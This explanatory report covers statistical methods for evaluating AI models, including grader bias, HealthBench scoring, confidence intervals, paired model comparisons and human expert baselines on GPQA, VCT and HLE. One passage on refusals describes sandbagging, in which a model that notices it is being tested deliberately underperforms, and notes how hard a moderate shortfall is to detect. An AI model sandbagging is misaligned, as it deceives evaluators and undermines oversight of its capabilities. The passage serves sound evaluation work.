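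score = overall average + grader's leniency + quality of the answering model + adjustment for this pair of grader and model.

The last term captures self-preference. Evaluators can add terms for answer length, question difficulty, or whether the grader is a person or a machine.

The real calculation treats the marks from 1 to 10 as steps on a hidden scale, because the distance from 9 to 10 may not equal the distance from 4 to 5. It also uses Bayesian statistics to give a range of plausible values for each term. If the whole range for a grader's leniency is below zero, the evaluator has good evidence that the grader is strict. If the range is wide and includes zero, the evaluator needs more marks.

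In one of the paper's examples, the graders mostly agreed about which answers were better but used different parts of the scale. This made alpha negative, a value that suggests severe disagreement. Alpha rose substantially after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average leniency. All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how to find a bias but not how common it is. The method also needs human marks as a reference and doesn't test whether those marks are right.

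### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses 48,562 criteria written by physicians to grade answers in 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion carries positive points for something the answer should contain or negative points for an error or a danger. The score for a conversation is the sum of the points for all the criteria the answer meets, divided by the maximum number of positive points (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026, *JHealthBench-L*). If the positive criteria are worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and an answer meets the first and third but also incurs a penalty of 8, it scores (10 + 4 − 8)/20, or 30%.

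OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader and compared its verdicts with physicians' on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, using macro F1. The F1 for each verdict, "met" or "not met", is twice the number of times the two graders agreed on it, divided by the total number of times they gave it. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. The lopsided example with an alpha of 0.24 has an F1 of 0.95 for "correct" and 0.29 for "incorrect", giving a macro F1 of 0.62.

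GPT-4.1's grades reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' grades. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 responses and got 0.707. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the macro F1 between physicians ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme, so the grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other.

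Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They disagreed on 28% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but on 13% where the medicine was uncertain, the same rate as where nothing was uncertain. Question writers can therefore prevent some disagreement by supplying the missing facts, though this factor explains only about 3% of the variation.

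Correct guidance can also differ between countries. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan, for example by replacing foreign emergency numbers and drug names, and compared the result with a plain machine translation. On the criteria they had modified, 17.7% of the grader's verdicts changed, compared with 7.3% from re-grading alone. The ranking of 18 models stayed roughly the same, so the problem would not have been visible from the leaderboard.

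More seriously, criteria catch only the errors their writers thought of. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took model answers to health questions, inserted a single medical error into each, and graded both versions. Clinicians reviewed a sample and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error could change a diagnosis or treatment. On HealthBench, the two versions most often received the same score. With ties counted as half a win, the original beat the faulty version 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a grader that ignored the errors. Wrong doses were among the errors the criteria caught least often, even though clinicians agreed that they mattered.

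AISI's rule against outside information has the same drawback. It makes grading more consistent, but the grader may give full marks to an answer that makes every listed point and adds something dangerous. The bicycle guidance includes a note about advice that could burst the tube, but a grader has to know what pressure is safe to apply it. More specific criteria would rely less on the grader's own knowledge than a broad one like this, but they would miss any problem their author didn't foresee.

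Farrow and colleagues tried adding a separate fact check, in which a model breaks the answer into claims and searches for evidence on each. They ran it on 380 pairs that the criteria had scored equally, and it caught about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been right. An expert would have to read them to find out.

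## Running the test and stating the uncertainty

A model's answers, and therefore its score, depend partly on how the evaluator runs it. Two teams can put the same questions to the same model and report different scores because one let it reason for longer or gave it a calculator.

### Getting the best out of a model

An evaluator has several settings to choose before the first question goes in:

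| Setting | What the evaluator decides | How it can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions around the question | A model that has to answer in one word can't work through a calculation first |
| Worked examples | How many solved questions to show, and which | Examples make the expected form and level of detail clear |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model may write out before its final answer | A low limit can cut off a long calculation |
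| Tools | Whether the model can use a calculator, run code or search the web | A calculator prevents slips in arithmetic, and a web search may turn up the test's own answers |
| Sampling settings | How much chance goes into picking each word, mainly through a number called the temperature | At a high temperature, answers vary more from one run to the next |

Trying many settings and reporting the best result is a form of cheating, even when unintentional. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, each with a true average of 60%, and chance moves each measured score by about 3 points. The best of the 20 will typically score 65% or 66%, but it will average 60% on new questions.

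AISI avoids this by dividing its questions into three sets. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen take the worked examples from a training set, compare techniques on a validation set, and run the best combination on a test set that was not used to choose it. They collect their usual five answers per question in both the comparison and the final run, so that a lucky answer is less likely to determine which technique they choose.

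They also tune each model separately, because some models improve a lot with worked examples while others are sensitive to the temperature. They spend more time on a model if it comes from an unfamiliar family, if new techniques have appeared, or if early results suggest it could beat the previous best. This is a reasonable way to look for new dangers, but it makes models harder to compare, since part of a new model's lead may come from the extra tuning.

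Ideally, AISI would repeat the exercise for each kind of user, with only the tools that user would have. In practice, it does this once, with as wide a range of techniques as it can, and so estimates only the upper bound, meaning what a highly skilled user could get out of the model. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen admit that this is a compromise, but defend it partly on the grounds that tools now limited to experts may soon be part of ordinary chatbots. Even this upper bound is provisional, because someone may later find a better prompt.

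According to NAAIMES, whether it is fair to compare models that had different prompts depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If the evaluator wants to know how models respond to a particular prompt, the prompt and settings should be the same for every model. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, prompts may differ, because a shared prompt is a poor test of any model it doesn't suit. Grading should be the same for every model in both cases. Under NAAIMES, evaluators who tune a prompt should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

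### Do developers' own scores hold up?

Developers have a motive to choose settings that raise their models' scores. To check for this, Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on eight leading models released between 2023 and 2025, each from a different developer, and compared its results with the published scores.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
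| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. The data rule out gross inflation but are weaker evidence against modest inflation, because a difference had to exceed about two standard errors, or 4 to 6 points, to count as significant. The check is also more lenient than it should be, because the standard errors include variation from which questions are on the test. Both scores come from the same 198 questions, so that variation largely cancels out when they are compared.

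Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that the company had endorsed. Six of the other seven published scores are higher than Epoch's, and the seven are 1.1 points higher on average. If each published score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, at least six of the seven would be higher about one time in 16. This is only weak evidence that developers choose slightly better settings. A one-point gap doesn't matter much unless someone uses it to claim first place.

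### Settings to report

Nobody can repeat a test without knowing how the first team ran it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department for innovation and industry, asks evaluators to disclose the model version, temperature, prompts and scoring method, among other things. For a question-answer evaluation, a full list would look like this:

- the exact model version and the date of the test
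- the version of the question set, and any questions left out
- the system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every question), the wording around each question and any worked examples
- the reasoning effort, the temperature and the limit on the length of an answer
- the tools, including whether the model could search the web
- the number of answers per question and the rule for combining them
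- the grader's version and prompt, and how many of its marks people checked
- the number of refusals and failed runs
- the uncertainty of the score, and any ties between the evaluator and the developer.

ISED makes an exception for questions that would help someone build a weapon. Evaluators should withhold these and instead describe how they made and validated the set, perhaps with some harmless examples.

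### The standard error

If evaluators replaced the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond with 198 others of the same kind, a model's score would change a little. The standard error estimates the typical size of that change. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from an imaginary pool of all the questions that could have been there. If each answer is simply right or wrong and *p* is the share of right answers on *n* questions, then

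standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 94% on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06/198), or about 1.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 91% to 97%. To halve the interval, evaluators would need four times as many questions.

The interval covers only sampling error. It doesn't account for errors in the answer key, a biased grader or a badly chosen prompt, any of which could move the score by more than 3 points.

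Asking each question several times removes some of the luck. A score varies because of which questions are on the test and because of how the model happened to answer them. With *K* answers per question, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

(variance between questions + average variance between answers to the same question / K) / n.

Miller works through a case in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance by a third, four by half, and an unlimited number by two-thirds. By the same formula, AISI's five answers reduce it by 53%, which is most of the reduction possible through repetition. Reducing the variance by more than two-thirds requires more questions.

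Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so five answers to each of 198 questions do not amount to 990 independent results. Counting them that way would shrink the standard error for a score of 94% to less than 0.8 points. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applied this method to repeated runs of a coding test and found that the resulting interval was too narrow for a claim about similar problems. For a claim about those exact problems, the interval was about twice as wide as necessary, because the calculation treated differences in difficulty as noise.

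*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends statistical models that estimate how hard each question is and how much of the variation in scores comes from the questions. An evaluator can then report separately how well an AI model did on the test and how well it would probably do on similar tests.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, though it seems to take less computation than repeating each question. At a temperature of zero, a model that would otherwise pick the right answer to a true-or-false question 60% of the time picks it every time, and one that would pick it 40% of the time never does. The answers stop varying, but each question now counts as all or nothing, so the score depends more on which questions were chosen, and repeating them can't reduce that uncertainty.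 Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself, which in one of Miller's examples rises from 67% to 75% with no change in what the model knows.

### Questions that come in groups

The formula for the standard error treats every question as a separate draw. Ten questions about one passage of text are not separate, because a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for questions that belong together:

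clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here *s̄* is the average score, and the sum runs over every pair of different questions *i* and *j* in the same group, counting each pair twice. If the model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error hardly changed.

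Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much grouping can increase the uncertainty in a score. The experiment tested a small mathematics model on grade-school problems generated from templates by filling in different names and numbers. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the typical spread in scores between draws was 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from ten templates, the spread was 9.2 points, but the ordinary 95% intervals were no wider, and only 51% of them contained the true score.

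A standard formula from survey research explains most of this. If each group has *m* questions and the correlation within groups is *ρ*, grouping multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

In Qiu's experiment *ρ* was about 0.74, so using ten problems per template multiplied the variance by 7.7, and the 100 problems were worth about 13 independent ones. Resampling whole templates from the test results, a common way to correct for grouping, still gave intervals that were too narrow, because ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates differ. Estimating *ρ* beforehand from other questions and widening the interval accordingly worked better.

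The correlation isn't always so high, and Qiu found a value of about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software project. An evaluator who writes ten variants of each question should therefore measure the correlation before deciding how many independent questions to count. The range of subjects also matters. On MMLU, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) found that scores varied more between subjects than between wordings of the prompt.

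### Comparing two models

In an invented example, models A and B answer the same 200 questions. Model A gets 160 right (80%) and model B gets 146 right (73%).

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 136 | 24 |
| A wrong | 10 | 30 |

Model A's 95% interval is about 74% to 86%, and model B's is about 67% to 79%. The models may still be distinguishable despite the overlap, because both answered the same questions, so model A can't have scored higher by getting easier ones. The 166 questions on which they had the same result don't help show which is better. On the other 34, model A alone was right on 24 and model B alone on 10. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur only about 2% of the time.

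This is McNemar's test, which suits right-or-wrong answers. For graded answers, evaluators can calculate the difference between the two models' scores on each question, then the standard error of the average difference. In the example, this standard error is 2.9 points, so the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about 1 to 13 points. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of questions gives a standard error of 4.2 points and an interval that includes zero.

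Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* leaderboard uses the overlap rule, which counts one model as better than another only if the bottom of the first model's interval is above the top of the second's. In the example, that would require a lead of nearly 12 points. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) points out that checking for overlap ignores the correlation between models and makes too many pairs look equal. The rule seldom declares a false winner, but it discards information that anyone with the question-by-question results already has.

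Paired tests still leave many leaderboard positions in doubt. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro and found that four of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate reliably, even with 12,032 questions. An automated grader adds more noise. On Arena-Hard, a set of open prompts, *Pinned and Still Unstable* could not separate six of nine neighbouring pairs when a Gemini model graded each answer once. For three of those six pairs, the variation between grading runs was enough by itself to prevent separation.

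Evaluators can work out in advance how small a gap a test could detect. Miller's formula for two models, with the usual 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of catching a real gap, is

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K)/n).

Here *ω²* measures how much the gap between the models varies from question to question, and each *σ²* is a model's average variance between answers to the same question. Using 198 questions and invented but plausible values for the other terms, Miller calculates that the smallest detectable gap is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Five answers would give 8.4 points. Detecting a 3-point gap would take nearly 1,000 questions, even if each model's answers to the same question never varied. The best models on GPQA Diamond get nearly everything right, which leaves less room for variation and makes smaller gaps detectable.

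### When the question set is small

The 1.96 in the confidence interval comes from the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. With few questions, the curve fits badly. For a model that gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the model could still get some of another 20 questions wrong.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrapping, which resamples the test results to see how much the average moves, was no better. They recommend the Wilson interval, a corrected formula available in standard software, or a simple Bayesian calculation. For the model that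 answered 20 out of 20 questions correctly, both give a lower limit of about 84%.

Miller considers the bell curve good enough when there are many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree for tests with thousands of questions. The choice of interval makes little difference for GPQA Diamond. The Wilson interval for 186 right out of 198 runs from 89.7% to 96.5%, about a point lower than the bell-curve interval. ISED's guidance gives an interval of 74% to 89% for 83 right out of 100, which matches Wilson's formula. The choice matters most when evaluators split a test by subject and draw conclusions from 20 questions on one topic.

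### Right once or right every time

An average score may not show whether a model is reliable. Suppose a model scores 97% on single attempts. If it has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, it will get a given question right four times in a row only 89% of the time. If it always answers the same 97 out of 100 questions correctly and always misses the other three, it will get 97% of the questions right four times in a row. Evaluators have to ask each question more than once to tell these cases apart.

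*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), released by Google DeepMind in November 2026, tests this kind of reliability in 18 models with 544 prompts. Most people find the tasks easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related versions, and a model has to succeed repeatedly on the same prompt as well as on its variations.

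The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and they succeeded at least once in four tries in every family of related prompts. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues chose 12 models to illustrate the gap. Each succeeded at least once in 98.5% or more of the families, but the lowest score for consistent success was 18.6%. Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

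Each family grew from a seed prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong in at least one of four attempts, and reviewers kept only seeds on which a failure would look absurd. This selection favours questions that models get wrong, much as HLE's filter did, so the 85.8% does not estimate how often these models are consistent on easy questions in general. A single model's score of 86% on 136 families also has a standard error of about 3 points, so some of the differences within the top five may be due to chance.

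The right measure depends on the claim. A company that wants to process invoices without supervision needs the model to succeed every time. For some kinds of misuse, one success among many attempts could be enough, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen note that the best of several answers may then be more informative than the average. They caution that the best answer has to be better than the others, not just one the grader happened to score highly. A novice who can't tell which of ten answers is right also gains less from the best one than its score suggests.

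### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses the other 50. Its score is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 points either way, but that interval doesn't account for questions the model refused and could have answered. If it could have answered all 50 correctly, its score without refusals would have been 85%. Refusals also aren't random. A model with safeguards is most likely to refuse questions that sound dangerous, which are often the ones the evaluator cares about most. Someone who gets around the safeguards may be able to get those answers.

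NAAIMES therefore accepts that evaluators measuring the most a model can do may have to adjust their prompts to reduce refusals. Evaluators who want to know what ordinary users will get should leave the refusals in. In both cases, the report should give the number of refusals. For this result, the range from 60% to 85% is a less misleading summary than either figure alone.

A model may also be able to tell that it is being tested, for instance because the questions read like an exam. This is harmless in a test of knowledge if the model still answers as well as it can. But it could give worse answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and the score would then understate what it knows. The statistics in this section would not correct that error. Averaging five answers per question would give the same false result, and a larger test would only narrow the interval around it.

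Extreme cases of deliberate underperformance would be visible in the score. Blind guessing on 200 four-option questions gives about 50 right answers, and rarely fewer than 38. A model that got only 20 right would almost certainly be recognising correct answers and avoiding them, unless the scoring was faulty. A moderate shortfall looks the same as ignorance or a poor prompt, so evaluators have to look for it by comparing the score with the model's performance on ordinary tasks that need the same knowledge.

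All these problems make a low score weaker evidence than a high one. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found the right way to ask. Evaluators who report that a model can't do something dangerous should therefore describe how hard they tried to make it succeed.

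## Comparing models with human experts

An expert baseline is the score of qualified people on the same questions as the model, measured under stated conditions. The conditions matter because human scores, like model scores, depend on elicitation. A chemist with two minutes per question will score lower than the same chemist with an afternoon and a library, and a model may beat the first score but not the second. Readers therefore can't interpret a claim that a model "beats experts" without knowing the conditions.

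### Choices that can reverse the result

Suppose a model scores 70% on a test about plant diseases. The human scores below are invented, but each could be reported honestly for the same test.

| What the evaluator decides | A baseline the model beats | A baseline the model loses to |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as an expert | Botany students, 58% | Plant pathologists with ten years' practice, 76% |
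| Time | Three minutes per question, 61% | Up to an hour per question, 78% |
| Web access | None, 64% | Full access, 75% |
| Pay | A fee for each answer, 60% | An hourly wage and a bonus for a high total, 73% |
| Range of questions | All crops, 55% | Only the crops they work on, 80% |

Which baseline to use depends on the claim. Readers need the right-hand column to judge whether the model could replace a call to a specialist, but they can use the left-hand column to judge whether it gives better advice than a busy general adviser.

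At AISI, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found it very helpful to agree on the details of the comparison beforehand with the people who will use the results, including whether they would be concerned if a model beat that particular group of experts. If evaluators wait until the scores are in, anyone who dislikes the result can ask for a comparison with more or less skilled experts.

Web access has also become harder to define. In 2023 it mostly meant a search engine and some papers, but it now includes chatbots that may answer the question. If some participants paste the questions into a chatbot, the baseline partly measures the chatbot's performance. Evaluators have to forbid this and check for it, or describe the result as the score of people working with AI.

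### GPQA's experts

GPQA has one of the most widely quoted expert baselines. Experts scored 65% on its questions, while skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%. The experts' score rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes they acknowledged in retrospect.

The 65% is the fairer number to compare with a model's score, because a model's score isn't adjusted for mistakes, such as a dropped minus sign, that it might recognize after reading the solution. The 74% is more useful as evidence about the questions, because it is closer to the share of answers that experts accept as correct after seeing the question author's reasoning.

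Both numbers are for people answering questions in their own field. Suppose a biologist, a chemist and a physicist each took a whole test split equally among the three sciences, and scored 65% in their own field and 34% in the other two. Each would get about 44% overall. A model that scored 55% would beat each of them, but it would lose to the three together if each answered only the questions in their own field. Beating every individual expert on the whole test is therefore a much weaker result than beating experts in their own subjects, and a model with broad knowledge will usually achieve it first.

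### Two baselines for the Diamond questions

Artificial Analysis gives the 65% and 34% as human scores on GPQA Diamond, but those scores are for the larger set of questions from which GPQA's makers chose Diamond. The published expert accuracy on Diamond itself is 81.3%. That isn't a sound baseline either, because the makers used the same experts' answers to choose the questions.

In a hypothetical example, two experts check 1,000 questions. Any expert has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the other half, so experts average 65%. The makers keep a question only if both experts answer it correctly.

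| | Questions written | Questions kept | Right answers from a new expert on the kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 500 | 405 | 364 |
| Harder half | 500 | 80 | 32 |
| Total | 1,000 | 485 | 396 |

The two checkers score 100% on the kept questions because the makers dropped every question that either of them missed. A new expert would score about 82%. The kept questions really are easier for experts, which accounts for the increase from 65% to 82%. The remaining increase to 100% is due to the checkers' luck.

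By the same logic, GPQA's checkers should have scored 100% on Diamond. The published figure is 81.3%, so some questions must have been included even though an expert first got them wrong, probably because the expert then conceded a clear mistake. The score depends on the selection rule as well as on what experts know. Requiring most outsiders to fail also removes questions that are easy for everyone, which may leave a set that is harder for experts too. Measuring the net effect on expert scores would require testing experts who had no part in the selection.

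OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company recruited experts with PhDs to compare with its model o1, and that o1 was the first model to surpass them on GPQA Diamond. According to a news passage reposted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, OpenAI put the experts' score at just under 70%.

With one answer per question, o1 scored 77.3%, about eight points above OpenAI's experts and four points below the 81.3% baseline. The claim that a model had overtaken PhDs on these 198 questions therefore depended on which baseline people used.

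OpenAI's baseline is the better of the two, because its experts' answers didn't affect which questions were on the test. But the announcement doesn't state how many experts there were, how long they had, what they were paid, or whether they answered only in their own fields. If one expert answered each question, the standard error of the experts' overall score would be about 3.3 points.

The overall score also combines very different results across subjects. The o1 model got 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Without the experts' scores in each subject, readers can't tell whether o1 beat the chemists. OpenAI concluded only that the model was better at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve".

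Comparisons can also mislead when models get more attempts than experts. OpenAI also reported scores based on each model's most common answer across 64 attempts at each question. This added only 0.7 points for o1, but it raised o1-preview, an early version, from 73.3% to 78.3%, and GPT-4o from 50.6% to 56.1%. For a fairer comparison with one expert's single attempt, the model should also get one attempt, or several experts should vote.

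For current models the choice of baseline on Diamond hardly matters, since the best of them score around 95%.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Experts had conditions that should have helped them on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio released in 2025. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, 221 of them with an image. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, and neither group knew who the other was. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search.

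For the baseline, the virologists averaged 22.1%, with each answering a subset of questions tailored to their declared areas of expertise. They had internet access, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

| Model | Score on the whole test | Percentile among the virologists |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43.8% | 94th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75th |

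These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the table shows how soon models overtook the experts but not their current lead. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first to beat the median virologist. *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark*, a newsletter summary, reports that all but one of the frontier models tested outperformed the experts.

o3's score of 43.8% and the virologists' average of 22.1% are not fully comparable, because o3's score is for the whole test and the virologists' average is for their own subsets. The percentiles are fairer because they compare the model with each virologist on the questions that virologist answered. By this measure, o3 did better than 94% of the virologists. About a quarter of them did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their own areas, even though its score was about 1.5 times their average.

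"Expert" is a loose term here. *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark* calls the people who wrote and validated the questions "PhD-level virologists", but SecureBio required at least one year of graduate-level research experience. They averaged just under six years, so many were well qualified, but the minimum would admit someone early in a PhD. The human baseline is also uncertain because it relies on self-declared expertise. A virologist who claims expertise in a method they have used only twice will get questions about it and lower the baseline.

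People with web access may have done so badly on questions in their own areas because, as SecureBio points out, each answer in the key represents what a few virologists agreed on. Individual experts were worse than expected at finding that consensus, while models, which learn from the writings of a whole field, were surprisingly good at it. If that is right, the test compares one person with something like the pooled opinion of many. Virologists with a failed experiment usually ask several colleagues, so a small group conferring might be a more realistic comparison and would probably score above 22.1%.

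Some of the questions may also be ambiguous or have the wrong recorded answer. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which the models consistently disagreed with the recorded answer. To help explain the low individual scores, evaluators could give a sample of questions to new groups of virologists and have each group agree on an answer. If the groups mostly reached the recorded answers, the low scores would reflect the limits of working alone. If the groups agreed with each other but not with the recorded answers, those answers would need checking.

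### Where HLE's 90% came from

Journalists often report that human experts score about 90% on HLE. In February 2026, for example, Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) compared the best model's score of 48.4% with that of experts, who "score around 90% in their respective domains", but gave no source for the expert figure.

The claim that people score nearly 90% on Humanity's Last Exam goes back at least to 1 August 2025, when it appeared on the blog of Galileo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI models. *Why AI Still Score Low on Humanity's Last Exam* (Bronsdon, 2025) attributes the figure to "the benchmark's research findings". The post is unreliable because it contradicts itself. It says in one place that the best models barely reach 30%, and in another that GPT-4 and Claude score more than 80% on the same questions. It also attributes the human score to graduate students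 in the introduction and to domain experts later on.

By October, Laurent (2025) had repeated the figure in a longer report from IntuitionLabs, a software company, and calculated a gap of 60 to 80 points between models and experts. He cited Bronsdon's post and a copy of the HLE paper's abstract, which contains no human score. An apparently later web version of the report describes a gap to experts "rather than a directly measured overall human score".

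Phan and colleagues never published a measured expert score for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Any claim that experts score about 90% on HLE may come from one of two figures for MMLU, though this is a guess. In their abstract, Phan and colleagues write that models achieve "over 90% accuracy" on MMLU, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8% on it.

The 90% figure is also implausibly high. In the HLE team's own audit, experts disagreed with the answer key on an estimated 15.4% of questions. Someone who always gave the answer those experts considered right would therefore score around 85%, give or take five points. Real specialists would presumably do worse, since even an ornithologist may not know how many tendons are supported by a particular bone in a hummingbird's tail.

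The audit was the closest thing to a human baseline, but the team published only the rate of disagreement, not the scores of the students who solved the questions. Phan and colleagues nevertheless write that the models' low scores show a significant gap to "the expert human frontier". This is reasonable if the frontier means about 1,000 contributors who each answer the questions they wrote. That comparison doesn't show how a typical specialist would do on someone else's question in the same field.

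The models' failures don't show how well human experts would do, since a question that is hard for models may be easy or impossible for people. Researchers could get a proper baseline by giving a random sample of the questions to specialists in each subject who hadn't written or reviewed them. That would be expensive with more than a hundred subjects, but a few hundred answers would be enough for a rough figure.

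### Paying people to try

AISI once paid participants a base rate for each answer and a bonus for each correct one. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that, despite the bonus, some participants rushed the questions that looked too hard.

A fixed bonus for correct answers does least to encourage effort on the hardest questions, which are usually the ones where the comparison with a model matters most. Suppose a chemist is paid £4 per question plus £8 for a correct answer, and faces a question that would take half an hour to answer carefully, with an even chance of success. A careless answer takes one minute. The careful answer takes 29 minutes longer and earns an extra £4 on average, or about £8 an hour. If the chance of success is only one in ten, the extra work earns less than £2 an hour. To make it worth £40 an hour, the bonus would have to be about £39 in the first case and £193 in the second.

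Rushing can easily change whether a human expert outscores a model. Suppose an expert who tried hard would get 70 of 100 questions right, including 12 of the 30 hardest. If the expert rushes those 30 and gets them all wrong, the score drops to 58%, and a model with 65% appears to beat the expert.

Evaluators can't fix this by deleting the rushed answers. The expert got 58 of the other 70 questions right, so the baseline would be 83%, which is much too high. Evaluators could compare the model with the expert on those 70 questions alone, but that would leave out the hardest part of the test.

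Other payment schemes also have weaknesses. An hourly wage removes the reason to rush but pays people just as much for working slowly. A bonus for the best total score may encourage participants to look for leaked answers or ask a chatbot. AISI found that it helps somewhat to work with people and groups it has known for a long time. Before large experiments, it also asks colleagues how they would get the money without doing the work. Recording the time spent on each question is an easy additional check, as long as evaluators review the times during a pilot, when they can still change the pay.

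### How many experts

AISI uses power calculations to decide how many people it needs if the aim is to find out whether a model significantly outperforms them. Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference that really exists. To compare two groups of independent right-or-wrong answers, with the usual 5% rate of false alarms and 80% power, the number of answers needed in each group is

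n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For experts at 65% and a model at 75%, this is 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.1875)/0.01, or about 325 answers per group.

The experts' answers won't be independent if each person answers several questions, because a strong expert tends to get many of them right and a weak or bored one gets many wrong. The correction is the same as for questions that come in groups. If each expert answers ten questions and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, the required number grows by a factor of

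1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9.

The evaluator then needs about 620 human answers, or 62 experts. At half an hour per question, that is 310 hours of expert work.

Giving each expert more questions reduces the number of people to recruit but increases the total work:

| Questions per expert | Human answers needed | Experts needed | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 325 | 325 | 163 |
| 5 | 455 | 91 | 228 |
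| 10 | 620 | 62 | 310 |
| 20 | 940 | 47 | 470 |
| 50 | 1,920 | 38 | 960 |

The baseline needs at least 33 or so experts (325 × 0.1), however many questions each one answers. If only five chemists take the test, the result mostly reflects the abilities of those five rather than of chemists in general, even if each spends a month on it.

The size of the gap matters even more. To distinguish 65% from 70%, the evaluator would need about 1,370 independent answers per group, or around 260 experts answering ten questions each. Detecting a gap as large as the one between o3 and the virologists would take only about 70 independent answers per group, or 14 experts answering ten questions each.

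These numbers assume that the people and the model answer separate samples of questions. If they answer the same questions, a question-by-question comparison will often need fewer answers. On a small test, however, several experts may have to answer each question (about three, with 620 answers to 198 questions). Their answers will then be correlated, because some questions are harder than others.

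### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lists what a developer should disclose about its human baseline:

- the number of participants, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them
- their scores, with a reason if the evaluators summarised them differently from the model's
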